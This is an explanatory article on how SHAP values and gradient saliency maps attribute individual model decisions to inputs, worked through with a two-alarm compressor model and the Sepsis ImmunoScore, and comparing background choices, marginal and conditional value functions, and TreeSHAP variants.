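# SHAP values and gradient saliency as explanations of individual decisions in safety-critical systems

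## What is being explained, and what a safety officer may ask of it

SHAP values and gradient saliency maps are two methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Both give each input, such as a temperature reading or one pixel of an X-ray, a number that represents how much it contributed to the output. A list of these numbers is called a feature attribution. Engineers and clinicians mostly use SHAP for tabular data and gradient saliency for images. Both methods give local explanations, which means they explain the model's output for one case, such as one patient, rather than the model as a whole.

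*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. It distinguishes this from interpretability, defined as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Every output of a model can therefore have an attribution even if nobody understands how the model works internally.

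### From readings to a recommendation

A model here is a function that takes in numbers and returns a number. Developers train the function instead of writing it by hand. They choose a general form with many adjustable settings, collect past cases with known outcomes, and run a procedure that changes the settings until the outputs fit those outcomes. They can then freeze the settings so that the model always returns the same number for the same inputs.

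A model's inputs are its features, and its numerical output is its score. A score is a prediction when it stands for something not yet known, such as whether a machine will fail or whether a patient has a blood infection. Scores often look like probabilities, but whether they are depends on how the developers built them.

A model's score is a prediction, which only describes. The output becomes a prescriptive decision, meaning one that recommends or triggers an action, once someone picks a threshold and attaches an action to the scores on one side of it. Training fits the model's settings to data, but people choose the threshold after weighing missed failures against false alarms. SHAP and saliency usually explain the score rather than the result of comparing it with the threshold.

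Saliency maps rely on the gradient. Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises an image model's score by 0.002. The slope for that pixel is 0.002 divided by 0.01, or 0.2. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each input, calculated for vanishingly small changes to one particular image. The slopes may be quite different for another image. Neural networks, the usual models for images, have gradients that a computer can calculate quickly. Models built from decision trees do not have useful gradients, because each branch tests whether a reading lies above some cut-off. The score stays flat and then jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

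### Two systems in use

Tabular models take a row of readings and estimate a risk, such as that of a pump failing or a patient getting worse. One that hospitals now use is the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that is hard to recognise early. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues trained the model on 2,366 patient encounters, as they reported in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* in November 2024. The model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It uses 22 features, including age, blood pressure and procalcitonin, a marker of infection in the blood.

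*Sepsis ImmunoScore*, Innolitics' copy of the decision summary by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a score from 0 to 100, with cut-offs at 12.2, 30.6 and 87.2 separating low, medium, high and very high risk. The developers set the lowest cut-off to catch as many cases of sepsis as they could, and accepted a false-positive rate of 50%. That choice depends on a judgement about whether a missed case or a false alarm is worse, and no training data contain that judgement.

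The same document shows a sample results screen for a patient who scores 92. The list of parameters that increase the risk contains a respiratory rate of 63 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77 and five other readings. A shorter list of parameters that decrease it contains platelets, creatinine, age and a white-cell count of 11.5. The lists are based on SHAP values, which are positive for features that pushed the score up and negative for those that pulled it down. Mercy (2024), a hospital group that supplied blood samples for the work, wrote that showing how each factor affects the score helps the care team trust and understand the result.

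A white-cell count of 11.5 is a little above the usual adult range, and doctors treat a high count as a possible sign of infection, so a careful reader might well question why the list shows it lowering this patient's score. The list alone does not show whether raised white cells protect this patient or whether the model merely returned a lower score with this count than it would have with the counts of other patients.

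Strictly speaking, the ImmunoScore only makes a prediction, and others decide what to do about it. The FDA (2024) wrote in its order that nobody should use it as the sole basis for determining that a patient has sepsis. Fierce Healthcare reported in *LifeBridge Health deploys Prenosis' FDA-authorized AI tool to speed sepsis detection* that Sinai Hospital of Baltimore had used it on 75 patients in six weeks. The hospital group's chief of emergency medicine said in the article that the result would not typically change care in the emergency room, though it might help the doctors who take over afterwards. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Prenosis, found in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* that, across 6,027 encounters, it separated septic from other patients better than six standard scores and blood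 markers did. They still wrote that only a prospective study could demonstrate its clinical impact. Whether a score of 92 leads to a prescriptive decision depends on what action, if any, a hospital attaches to it.

Vision models take an image as a grid of brightness values, so even a small photograph supplies many thousands of features. Their uses in safety-critical work include finding tumours on scans and people in front of a car. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, checks photographs of the retina from adults with diabetes for damage caused by the disease. It returns one of two results: either the photographs show more than mild damage and the patient should see an eye specialist, or they do not and the patient should be screened again in twelve months. No clinician has to interpret the photographs first, so here the output is itself a recommended action.

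### A compressor with two alarms

Nobody can check a forest of a thousand trees by hand. A much smaller model makes the arithmetic visible. Take a gas compressor with a vibration alarm and a temperature alarm. Let V be 1 if the vibration alarm is on and 0 if it is off, and let T do the same for temperature. The model scores the risk of failure as

score = 0.2 + 0.2V + 0.3T

and recommends shutdown when the score is 0.45 or more. With both alarms off the score is 0.2 and the compressor keeps running. One morning both alarms are on. The score is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the model recommends shutdown. That shutdown is the decision to explain.

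The model is unusually easy to explain because its formula fits on one line, each alarm has its own term, and only four combinations of inputs exist. If the meaning of an attribution is unclear for this model, it will hardly be clearer for one with 22 features or one that takes a photograph as input.

### Four questions about one shutdown

Now picture a safety officer who has to approve the shutdown, or answer for it afterwards. The officer has the score, the recommendation and a number for each alarm. There are at least four things the officer might want to know:

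1. Which inputs did the model use?
2. Would it have advised otherwise had a reading been different?
3. Will it behave sensibly in similar cases?
4. Would acting on a reading's cause prevent the failure?

In a control room all four would probably come out as "why did it trip?", which is part of the trouble.

Asking which inputs the model used makes more sense for the ImmunoScore than for a model with only two inputs. Ten of the ImmunoScore's 22 features can be missing, and according to Innolitics the software then estimates them from the available readings. On the sample screen the patient's albumin was unavailable, so a full answer for that patient would have to include the software's estimate of it.

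Whether the recommendation would have been different depends on the threshold as much as the score. A reading can account for much of the score without changing the recommendation, or for very little of it and still move the score across the threshold.

The question about similar cases concerns more than the decision at hand. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in her account. The bank turns her down and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000, which she works out she can do in two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the suggestion will still hold when she is 34. Neither assumption follows from what the bank told her, because both depend on how the model behaves around her case, which she cannot see. An officer who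 concludes from this morning's shutdown what the model will do next month makes the same kind of assumption. Judging whether the model responds "sensibly" also requires an engineer, or someone else who knows compressors, to say what a sensible response would be.

The officer may also ask about the machine itself. The temperature alarm may be on because dirt has clogged the cooler, a bearing has begun to seize, or the sensor has drifted. The officer may care more about whether cleaning the cooler would save the compressor than about any other question on the list.

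### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Questions 1 to 3 call for model-level claims, that is, claims about how the model's output would change if its inputs changed. Anyone who can run the model can test such a claim. Put in a different value for T, run it again and read off the score; nobody has to go near the compressor. (Judging whether the result is sensible takes an engineer, but the behaviour that the engineer judges is still the model's.)

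Answering the question about preventing the failure requires a claim about how events would change if someone acted on the machine, the patient or the road. Running the model again cannot test that claim, because the formula has a term for the temperature alarm but none for a cooler or a bearing.

The score and the machine's safety can change independently. If unplugging the temperature sensor leaves its alarm off, T goes to 0 and the score falls by 0.3, but the compressor is as hot as before. If a mechanic replaces a worn seal that neither alarm detects, the machine becomes safer while the score stays at 0.7.

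The problem with the unplugged sensor also arises in hospitals. A drug that raises a septic patient's blood pressure changes one of the ImmunoScore's inputs, so it might lower the score while the infection continues. The FDA requires the label to state that the tool is not for monitoring how a patient responds to treatment, though this may not be the reason.

Sarpong and Commey make a related but slightly different distinction. They define the causal effect of a feature as the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on that feature from outside, and argue that most attribution methods instead measure associations relative to a chosen set of reference cases. The difference matters even if the officer cares only about the next score. Cooling the real compressor might also reduce its vibration, changing both T and V, and no one could know that from the formula. Sarpong and Commey call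 the confusion of attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains.

It is understandable to confuse a claim about the model with a claim about the real world. Günther and colleagues point out that earlier research on how people use explanations suggests that decision makers ultimately want conclusions about the real world. But an officer who suspects that the recommendation depends on one unreliable sensor needs a claim about the model, and can assess the state of the bearing later.

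### Where the two methods came from

Neither SHAP nor gradient saliency was developed to justify shutdowns. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to see what an image classifier had learned. Their network sorted pictures into 1,000 classes. For a given picture and class, they calculated the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel. They reasoned that small changes to the pixels with the steepest slopes would move the score most, and that these pixels could be expected to lie on the object. They also tried using the resulting maps to locate objects in pictures. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to another kind of classifier in 2010.

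SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. At least three methods already used Shapley values to explain models before Lundberg and Lee (2017) published *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The paper showed that six existing methods had a common form, a base value plus one number per feature, and that only Shapley values met three conditions Lundberg and Lee thought such numbers should meet. The base value is the expected output when none of the features are known. For the compressor, SHAP would take the difference between that value and 0.7 and divide it between the two alarms. Lundberg and Lee hoped that interpreting a model's output correctly would lead users to trust it appropriately.

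Both approaches are now common in applied research. In October 2026, Günther and colleagues counted SHAP among the most widely used methods for explaining a model after training. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found SHAP in 17 of the studies it covered, more than any other method, followed by Grad-CAM with 7. Grad-CAM is a descendant of gradient saliency that takes gradients at a layer inside the network and produces a coarser map of regions.

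The order is reversed for images. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes counts for brain imaging from two earlier reviews of explanation methods in medical and biomedical imaging. Grad-CAM and its close variants were the most used in both, with 23 uses in one review and 9 in the other, where SHAP had 2. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) describes the same split, with SHAP used mainly for tabular data and Grad-CAM for MRI scans.

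These are counts of research papers, so they do not show how many hospitals or plants give an attribution to the person making the decision. Wide use also does not mean that users agree on what they are computing. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audited papers that had applied Grad-CAM and related methods to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. Many did not fully describe the mathematics of their method, and often a reader could not tell from the description what the published heat map measured.

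## Computing SHAP values for a decision from tabular data

The compressor scored 0.7, and the average machine in its fleet scores 0.37. SHAP divides the difference of 0.33 between the two alarms using Shapley's formula and a value function, which defines the model's score when only some of the readings are known. Most of the disagreement in the literature is about the value function.

### Shapley's formula

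Lloyd Shapley assumed that for every subset of a game's players, which game theorists call a coalition, someone can state what that subset would earn alone. In SHAP the features take the place of the players and the score takes the place of their earnings. So v(S) is the score that the value function assigns when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

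φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty set.

The last bracket is the change in the score when feature i becomes known in addition to the features in S. The fraction before it is a probability, written using |S|, the number of features in S, and factorials (4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, there are n! possible orders. In |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them, the members of S come first, then i, then everything else, so the fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S are already known when i is revealed. The Σ adds up the changes, each multiplied by its probability. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when that feature is revealed.

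The compressor has two features, so there are two orders in which to reveal them. Suppose 10% of the machines in the fleet have the vibration alarm (V) on and half have the temperature alarm (T) on. With neither reading known, the score is the fleet average, 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.37. With V known to be on and T averaged, it is 0.55, and with T known to be on and V averaged, it is 0.52. With both known to be on, it is 0.7.

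If V comes first, it raises the score from 0.37 to 0.55, and T then raises it to 0.7. If T comes first, it raises the score from 0.37 to 0.52, and V then raises it to 0.7. V adds 0.18 and T adds 0.15 in both orders, so these are their SHAP values.

The order makes no difference here because the model is additive, meaning its output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. When those terms are linear, Lundberg and Lee show that each SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times its reading minus its average. The value is therefore 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) for V and 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) for T.

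### The properties that single it out

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties, which Sarpong and Commey restate for models:

1. Completeness: the values add up to the score with every feature known minus the score with none known. For the compressor, 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.7 − 0.37.
2. Symmetry: two features that change the score equally, whichever other features are known, get equal values.
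3. Dummy: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
4. Additivity: when one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values under those two.

Completeness means that SHAP values add up to the total being explained. This helps in checking software, because a wrong sum indicates a bug or a poor approximation. But any two numbers that add up to 0.33 satisfy completeness, so a list with the right sum may still be a bad explanation.

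The uniqueness proof starts with a game whose value is c when every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy property gives zero to everyone outside the group, and symmetry and completeness split c equally among its members. Once the score with nothing known has been subtracted, every value function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of such games, so additivity determines its attributions. For the compressor, the values of c are 0.18 for V alone, 0.15 for T alone and 0 for the pair. If the alarms reinforced each other in the model, the pair's game would have a positive value, and each alarm would also get half of it.

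The first serious objection concerns that equal split. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) notes that game theorists have called additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" properties that Shapley used. (They count three because they fold completeness into the set-up.) The paper's example is a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each averages zero. The score then counts as zero until every feature is known, so each of the d features gets 1/d of the output, even if one reading is enormous and the rest are small. The calculation is correct, but the formula has no information with which to tell the features apart.

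Lundberg and Lee used slightly different conditions. Besides completeness, which they call local accuracy, they required that features missing from the case get zero, and that a feature's value not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every coalition. They argued that these conditions make symmetry redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample, in which the model multiplies three on/off features that are all on in the case and nearly always off elsewhere. Shapley's formula gives each feature about a third of the output. A rule that reveals the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes gives nearly everything to the last feature, yet it also meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions. Adding symmetry back as a condition repairs the theorem.

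Sundararajan and Najmi raise a larger problem that is harder to fix. Shapley's theorem gives one set of attributions for each value function, and there are many to choose from.

### What the machine is compared with

The vibration alarm has a slightly larger SHAP value than the temperature alarm (0.18 versus 0.15), although its coefficient in the model is smaller. This is because vibration alarms are rare in this fleet and temperature alarms are common. The fleet is the background data, which SHAP compares the machine with and uses to fill in any values not yet known.

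Now compare the same machine with a single healthy one that has both alarms off.

| Readings known | Fleet as background | Healthy machine as background |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| V only | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| T only | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| SHAP value of V | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| SHAP value of T | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The order reverses between the two columns, even though the model, the machine and the recommendation are the same in both, and both lists are complete. A third background would give different values again. If the engineer compares the machine only with others whose temperature alarm is on, and one in ten of those also has the vibration alarm on, V gets 0.18 and T gets 0.

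The first list explains why this machine scores 0.7 when the fleet averages 0.37, and the second explains why it scores 0.7 when a healthy machine scores 0.2. Kumar and colleagues add that an average may be an odd thing to compare with, since there may be no real case that has it. For example, the compressor's only possible scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, so no machine can score 0.37.

An analyst can choose the background to suit the question. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an older man's risk of death, which a doctor might want to compare with the risks of other older men. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with someone who shares every feature the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that the explanation attributes the decision only to features the applicant can change.

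The background may also explain the puzzling white-cell count on the ImmunoScore's sample screen. If most patients in the background had counts above 11.5, a count of 11.5 would lower the score relative to theirs, even in a model where higher counts raise the score. Against a background of healthy people, the same count might raise it. A reader cannot tell from the screen which background was used.

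The background is often a small random sample. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the official SHAP tutorials widely use 100 rows. They argue that the background is part of what the values mean. A common way to save time is to replace the training data with a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this makes the values steadier from run toran, but that they can differ sharply from the values computed with the full training data. Using cluster centres changes the comparison, so the values may be steady without explaining the decision relative to the intended background.

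### Three ways to leave a reading out

A model cannot run with missing input values, so every value function has to fill them in. Three methods are common.

The simplest method fills in all the missing readings from one reference case, as in the healthy-machine column above. The marginal method, which many papers call interventional, fills them in from each background case in turn, regardless of the known readings, and averages the scores. The conditional method also averages the scores, but uses only background cases that match the known readings.

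Chen and colleagues explain that the marginal method is equivalent to computing one list of credits for each reference case and averaging the lists. In the compressor's fleet, 90% of machines have V off, and V's credit is 0.2 when one of them is the reference case. The other 10% have V on, and V's credit is then zero. The average is 0.18, as before.

The marginal and conditional methods agree when features are independent, but machine readings are usually correlated. In a different model, the score equals T. Half the machines are hot, so the average score is 0.5. A second temperature sensor agrees with T 90% of the time, but the model doesn't use it. When both sensors show "hot", the score is 1, so the SHAP values must add up to 0.5, the difference between this score and the average.

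Under the marginal method, knowing T raises the score from 0.5 to 1 and knowing the second sensor changes nothing, so T gets 0.5 and the second sensor gets 0. Under the conditional method, knowing that the second sensor shows "hot" makes it 90% likely that T does too, so the score with only that sensor known is 0.9. The second sensor therefore raises the score by 0.4 when it is revealed first and by 0 when it is revealed last, an average of 0.20. T raises the score by 0.5 when revealed first and by 0.1 when revealed last, an average of 0.30, so the second sensor gets two-fifths of the credit even though the model never reads it.

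With one cold machine as the reference, T would get 1 and the second sensor 0, but using a single reference also causes problems. A reading that matches the reference always gets zero. The values can also depend on an arbitrary choice in how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model in which, with a row of zeros as the reference, sex gets a value of 0 for a man if the data code men as 0, and −10 for the same man if they code men as 1.

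### The case for the marginal method

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gave the best-known argument for the marginal method. It starts by distinguishing the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the program. These are normally equal, but someone could enter any number, and the output would depend on that number regardless of the object's true features.

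Suppose someone sets the vibration alarm input to "on" and lets the other inputs vary as they usually do. Changing this input does not affect any machine's temperature, so the temperature readings keep their distribution across the whole fleet, which may differ from their distribution among machines that really vibrate. The marginal value function computes the average output under these conditions. In the notation of causal inference, this average is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], the expected output Y after someone sets the inputs in S to their values in the case being explained.

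Marginal SHAP thus describes an intervention on the model's inputs. It relies on only one causal fact, that a program's inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues state that this leaves open how the true features affect one another outside the computer. For the compressor's unplugged temperature sensor, marginal SHAP describes the reading's effect on the score but does not show whether the bearing is hot.

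In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional method. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they then assumed independent features and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they warn other researchers against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages better. In their version of the two-sensor example, the two readings always agree, and the conditional method gives exactly half the credit to the reading the model doesn't use.

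Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion by checking the properties. Under the dummy property, a feature that never changes the value function gets a value of zero. With the conditional method, a sensor the model ignores still changes the value function when its reading carries information about a sensor the model uses. The ignored sensor can therefore get a non-zero value without violating the dummy property, although most readers thought the property guaranteed zero for anything the model ignores. They tested this on records of 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model that ignored seven of the ten features, and conditional SHAP gave non-zero values to the ignored features.

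Sundararajan and Najmi also found that the conditional method fails on finely measured data if the software looks for exact matches. When no other patient shares any of a patient's readings, the first feature added already identifies that patient, so it receives all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same value, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Accepting near matches helps, but the results then depend on how close a match must be, and they found no principled way to decide that.

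### The case for staying near real data

The marginal method is clear, but it runs the model on inputs that describe machines that do not exist. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, describe this as splicing, in which the software joins some readings from one case to the remaining readings from another. If height and weight are both inputs, it will eventually combine a very tall person's height with a toddler's weight. The model never saw such a person in training, so nobody knows whether its output makes sense, but that output still enters the average.

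One of their experiments resembles fault detection in a plant. They generated sets of 10,000 artificial cases with 20 readings each. In 99% of the cases, all 20 readings were noisy copies of one hidden on/off state. In the other 1%, the first five readings followed the opposite state. A tree-based outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five readings highest, because they are what makes it unusual. The marginal method failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at very low noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional method made far fewer mistakes.

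For example, a monitor might raise its score when two temperature sensors disagree, which happens 10% of the time on real machines. If the SHAP calculation fixes one sensor at "hot" and draws the other's reading from the fleet regardless of the first, the sensors disagree half the time. The explanation then compares the machine with many faults that the calculation created by combining readings from different machines.

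Frye and colleagues' other main experiment used a network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, since other features carry much the same information. Averaged over the data, the marginal value of sex dropped to zero, but the conditional values were nearly the same for both networks.

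Frye and colleagues count this against the marginal method, because it hid a bias that remained. Sundararajan and Najmi worry, conversely, that the conditional method might attribute a decision to a feature the model does not use. Both are right about the facts, since the retrained network had largely stopped responding to the sex input but its decisions were still associated with sex. In *Null importance* (2026), Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye separate several meanings of "irrelevant" that people tend to confuse in such disputes. A feature such as the unused temperature sensor can be irrelevant to the function, because changing that input never changes the output, and still be statistically relevant, because it is associated with the outcome.

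Kumar and colleagues call the choice between splicing and the conditional method a catch-22. They accept the complaint about spliced inputs, and add that a model may have features that splicing is certain to turn into nonsense. For example, if one column is the product of two others, filling it in separately means it no longer equals that product. They also object that the conditional method's values depend on which columns someone happened to include.

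For example, suppose a model scores 1 only when two compressor alarms, V and T, are both on, and each alarm is on in half the fleet, independently of the other. When both are on, each gets a SHAP value of 0.375. Adding a column that copies T doesn't change the model's output, but under the conditional method it raises V's value to 0.417 and gives T and its copy 0.167 each. Their sum, 0.333, is less than T had alone. The marginal method would leave V and T at 0.375 and give the copy zero, provided the model ignores the copy.

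The marginal method better suits a safety officer who wants to know which inputs the model used, because it gives zero to a sensor whose cable could be cut without changing the score. Its weakness is the spliced cases, but an engineer can look at a sample of them to see how strange they are. They cause no problem for the compressor, since any combination of two alarms can occur. If a model checks whether redundant sensors agree, however, the problem is serious, and marginal values could well point to the wrong sensor. The conditional method suits an auditor who suspects that the model uses forbidden information indirectly. Other variants use a causal diagram of the features, but Chen and colleagues note that in most applications nobody has one.

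### Computing the values for a real model

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, from four for two features to 4,194,304 for the 22 in the ImmunoScore. With 100 background rows, an exact marginal calculation over every coalition would need about 419 million runs of the model for one patient. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. They count 24 algorithms that get around this by sampling or by exploiting the structure of a particular kind of model.

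Permutation sampling follows the description of the formula almost literally. The software draws a random order and a background row, then switches the row's readings to those of the explained case one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each switch. It repeats this with new draws and averages the changes for each feature. One pass through 22 features takes 23 runs of the model. The estimates are right on average, but halving their error takes four times as many passes.

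KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, turns the problem into a regression. Each coalition becomes one row of a table, with a 1 for every known feature and a 0 for every unknown one, and the coalition's score as the outcome. The software then fits a straight-line formula to the table by weighted least squares. With d features, a coalition of size s gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

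where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every coalition in the table, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

With 22 features, a coalition of one feature gets about 185,000 times the weight of a coalition of eleven. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so in practice the software forces the fit to pass through both, which guarantees completeness. In the compressor's case, their scores are 0.37 and 0.7. A linear fit with coefficients 0.18 and 0.15 also exactly matches the scores of the other two coalitions, 0.55 and 0.52.

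In practice, the coalitions are sampled when there are too many to list. KernelSHAP works with any model because it only needs to run the model, and by default it fills in missing readings by the marginal method, but it is slow. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit decisions, or roughly ten seconds per decision. Their model had ten features, and they used 100 background rows and up to 1,024 coalitions. Such runs draw a new background sample each time, so a second run on the same case can rank a different feature first.

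Hwang and colleagues describe two newer sampling methods that aim to make better use of each run. Leverage-score sampling chooses coalitions in a way that reduces the approximation error, and "compress then explain" picks a small background that represents the training data well. *FastSHAP* (2021) instead trains a second model to output SHAP values in a single pass. Once trained, this model produces explanations almost instantly, but it adds errors of its own, and Chen and colleagues list its estimates as biased.

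The conditional method is also difficult because analysts must estimate how the missing readings behave given the known ones. The data soon contain too few exact matches to the known readings. Chen and colleagues remark, for example, that few people are exactly 5.879 feet tall. Analysts can assume that the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, train a generative model to produce plausible readings, or train a surrogate to imitate the original model when inputs are missing. Frye and colleagues developed methods of the last two kinds. Each approach adds assumptions or another trained model, and with real data there is usually no correct answer to check the result against.

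### TreeSHAP and its two variants

TreeSHAP is a much faster method for models built from decision trees. Any path through a tree of modest depth uses only some of the features, so the algorithm can work through the branches instead of the coalitions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives its running time as proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves in each and D their depth. Listing the coalitions takes time proportional to TLM2ᴹ, where M is the number of features. For a thousand trees with 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 22 features, that is about 2.3 million steps for TreeSHAP and about 6 trillion for listing the coalitions.

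This figure is for the original variant, which its developers call path-dependent. To score a coalition, the algorithm walks down each tree. It follows the case's own branch when a split tests a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. It needs no background data because the tree already stores those shares.

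The interventional variant computes marginal SHAP values using background rows, one at a time. On the path to a leaf, only the tests on which the explained case and the background row give different results matter. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows that each path then behaves like a logical AND: a coalition leads to the leaf only if it contains every feature whose value must come from the case and no feature whose value must come from the background row. A simple formula gives the Shapley values of an AND, so the algorithm does not have to list the coalitions. Running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows.

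The two variants can disagree badly. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) presents two trees that return the same output for every input but get different feature rankings from path-dependent TreeSHAP. This flaw matters for anyone who has to defend the method's output.

The two temperature sensors illustrate this. Suppose the model outputs 1 only if both sensors read "hot", with half the machines hot and the sensors agreeing 90% of the time, as before. One tree tests sensor A first and then B, and another tests them in the opposite order. When both sensors read hot, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives A 0.475 and B 0.075 for the first tree, and the reverse for the second. The interventional variant gives each sensor 0.275 for both trees. The two trees produce the same output for every input, so the difference between their path-dependent explanations cannot reflect a difference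 in what the model does.

The reason is that a tree that tests A first stores the shares for B among hot machines, but not the shares for A given B. Developers intended the path-dependent variant to estimate conditional values, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that in general it approaches neither the conditional nor the marginal values, however much data there are. Frye and colleagues noticed the same bias towards features that trees test early.

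By 2023 the interventional variant was the default in the SHAP software, and the documentation recommended using 100 to 1,000 background rows. The "feature_perturbation" setting selects the variant, so an officer who receives TreeSHAP values can ask how it was set.

Faster methods exist for both. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) computes exact values in time that grows linearly with the size of the tree. Its introduction also mentions GPUTreeShap, which spreads the work over a graphics processor, and FastTreeShap, which stores intermediate results. For CatBoost, a library whose trees apply the same test across each level, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* presents a method that computes the values for every leaf in advance. Explaining a case then requires only looking up these values, which compare the case with the whole training set instead of a sample.

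Neural networks that read tabular data also have a fast approximation, DeepSHAP, which passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer. Like the path-dependent method for trees, it can give different values for two models that compute the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a network that multiplies three features, all 1 in the case and all 0 in the reference. If the network multiplies the first two and then the third, DeepSHAP gives them a quarter, a quarter and a half. If it multiplies the last two and then the first, DeepSHAP gives the first a half and the others a quarter each. Shapley's formula, applied to the model as a whole, gives each feature a third either way.

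### Log-odds or probability

When the score is a probability, someone has to choose whether to divide the probability itself or its log-odds among the features. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.7 has log-odds of about 0.85.

TreeSHAP adds up the attributions of the separate trees, so it works most naturally on the scale on which the model combines the trees' outputs. For boosted trees, that scale is usually log-odds, and the model converts the total to a probability at the end. For a random forest that averages probabilities, the scale is probability. Sarpong and Commey define attributions for classifiers on the score before conversion, while Hwang and colleagues define them on the probability itself, so two papers can both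 report "SHAP values" in different units.

Suppose the compressor's score is a probability of failure. Compared with the healthy machine, V had a SHAP value of 0.20 and T had one of 0.30. In log-odds, the SHAP values are 0.91 and 1.32, which add up to 2.23, the difference between the log-odds of 0.7 and 0.2. Reading 1.32 as a share of the risk would be a serious mistake.

SHAP values in log-odds cannot be converted to probabilities one by one, because the same step in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. Adding 1 takes a probability from 0.5 to 0.73, but from 0.95 only to 0.98. When the predicted probability is already near 0 or 1, a feature can have a large value in log-odds and barely change the probability. The two scales also have different starting points. If the two alarms are independent in the fleet, the average log-odds correspond to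 a probability of about 0.354, while the average probability is 0.37. With a varied background, the two scales can rank the features differently.

Probabilities are easier for most people to read, so they are usually the better choice for an officer or a clinician. Log-odds are better for an engineer checking a boosted-tree model, because the outputs of its trees add up on that scale.

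## Computing a gradient saliency map for a decision from an image

SHAP compares a case with other cases, and many of its difficulties come from choosing those other cases. Computing the plain gradient requires only the image, the network and a choice of which output to explain, so there are no comparison cases to choose.

### The slope of the class score

An image classifier computes one score for each class, such as "refer to a specialist" or "screen again in twelve months" for a photograph of a retina. A final step called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Saliency maps usually explain the score before softmax. The probability of one class can rise just because the scores of the other classes fall, so Simonyan and colleagues used the class's own score in a related experiment, where they used gradients to generate a typical picture of each class.

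In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights are the slopes for every image. A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind. Simonyan and colleagues therefore approximated it near one image x by a linear formula:

S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + Σ wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here S is the class score, δᵢ is a small change to pixel i, and wᵢ is the slope of S with respect to that pixel. The computer runs the network on the image, then applies the chain rule from the score back through the layers to the pixels. This single backward pass gives every slope.

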